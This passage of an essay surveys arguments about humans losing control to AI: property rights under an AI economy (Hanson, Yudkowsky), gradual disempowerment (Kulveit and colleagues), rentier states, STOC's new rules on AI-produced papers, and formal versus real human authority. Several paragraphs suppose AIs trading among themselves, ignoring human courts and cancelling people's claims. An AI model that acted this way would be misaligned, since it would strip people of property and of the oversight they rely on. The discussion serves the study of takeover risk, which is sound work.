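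People can rob one group without endangering property among themselves. British settlers took almost all of Tasmania from its inhabitants in the early nineteenth century and went on enforcing each other's land titles. This is consistent with Hanson's argument, since the Tasmanians had no established place in British law or trade, but it suggests that his condition about integration matters a great deal. If AIs traded mostly with each other and settled disputes in their own system, they would lose little by ignoring human courts.

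Hanson didn't expect people to keep everything they owned. He thought future societies would refuse to enforce laws that gave most income to a few ancients, but would probably respect limited claims, such as claims to land or sunlight. Even a tiny fraction of such a rich economy would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky challenged him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would throw out the old laws. This is hard for Hanson to answer, because AIs that could cancel people's large claims could presumably cancel the small ones too. Small claims are protected mainly because honouring them costs very little.

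### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control without anyone breaking the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment, and argue that it requires neither a winning project nor AIs that plan together to take power. People influence society partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because institutions need them. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army has a reason to keep them reasonably content, whether or not it cares about them.

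AI could gradually remove that reason. A firm replaces some of its staff because its competitors are doing so, and a government automates an office to save money. Each decision may be sensible, but together they leave institutions needing people less. The changes can also reinforce each other, since companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of its income falls from 100% to 1%. People would have ten times their previous income, but AIs and the institutions they run would have 99 times as much as people. If AIs then bid up the price of land and energy, people might struggle to afford food despite their higher incomes.

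States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI companies by the number of tokens their models process, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states with little incentive to look after their citizens. It claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments have spent oil money on extensive public services, though their citizens can't vote their rulers out. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. The order of events may therefore matter, which supports the paper's advice to pass such a tax before governments stop depending on workers.

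*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A slow process gives people more chances to object through strikes, elections or new laws. But those methods work best while employers and governments still need people, so objecting late may achieve much less than objecting early.

### Using, understanding and controlling AI

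People can share in AI's gains by using its products, understanding its discoveries, or owning and governing the systems. People who share in one way may not share in the others. For example, a patient can benefit from a drug without understanding its chemistry or owning the company that makes it.

Use of AI has spread furthest, partly through open-weight models. But using an AI can weaken a person's control over their own decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort someone's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand.

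The same study connects these cases to gradual disempowerment. Before workers compete with AIs acting alone, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. Employers will prefer those people if they work faster, even if they let the AI make too many of the judgements. Much of the economy's work could then reflect values that few people would have chosen, even though a person would still nominally be doing each job.

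Understanding is harder to share. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of AI. The organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that it is now much easier to produce a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why it matters. They worried that speakers would not be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

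Each STOC paper now needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the work.

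The video is a fairly weak test, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. The organisers describe the new rules as experiments, but they still treat a correct proof as insufficient if no author can explain it. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but the check doesn't explain the idea behind it.

Human attention is also limited. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years, even though no author may submit more than five. The committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers even if every paper had only one reader. Members may use AI, but the organisers expect them to make their own judgements. If AIs keep producing results faster than people can read them, people will have to choose which ones to understand.

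People can still understand far more of what AIs do than chimpanzees understand of what people do. Vinding quotes Hanson's reply to the idea that people will understand future machines no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about minds in general. Researchers were soon able to simplify OpenAI's 3-SAT proof, for example. But general knowledge about minds doesn't explain everything they do. A chess player may know exactly how a program chooses its moves and still not see why a particular move wins.

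People also own and govern AI systems, whereas chimpanzees never owned or governed humans. People own the companies, the chips and the land under the data centres, and anyone with a pension invested in Alphabet or Meta owns a tiny part of an AI developer. Most people own little or none of these assets, so even if AI's owners earned a large return, most people could receive little or none of it.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership would be enough to protect even the owners. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he imagined a small group of people who formally owned a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but didn't produce anything or make the decisions. He compared them to absolute monarchs who became figureheads. He thought their property rights might survive because keeping people alive would be very cheap, but he didn't think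 anyone could count on that.

For now, people make major decisions about AI systems, such as Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to regain control. For example, a government might keep the legal right to switch off an AI that ran its hospitals and power grid, but be unable to use that right because nobody remembered how to run them without the AI.
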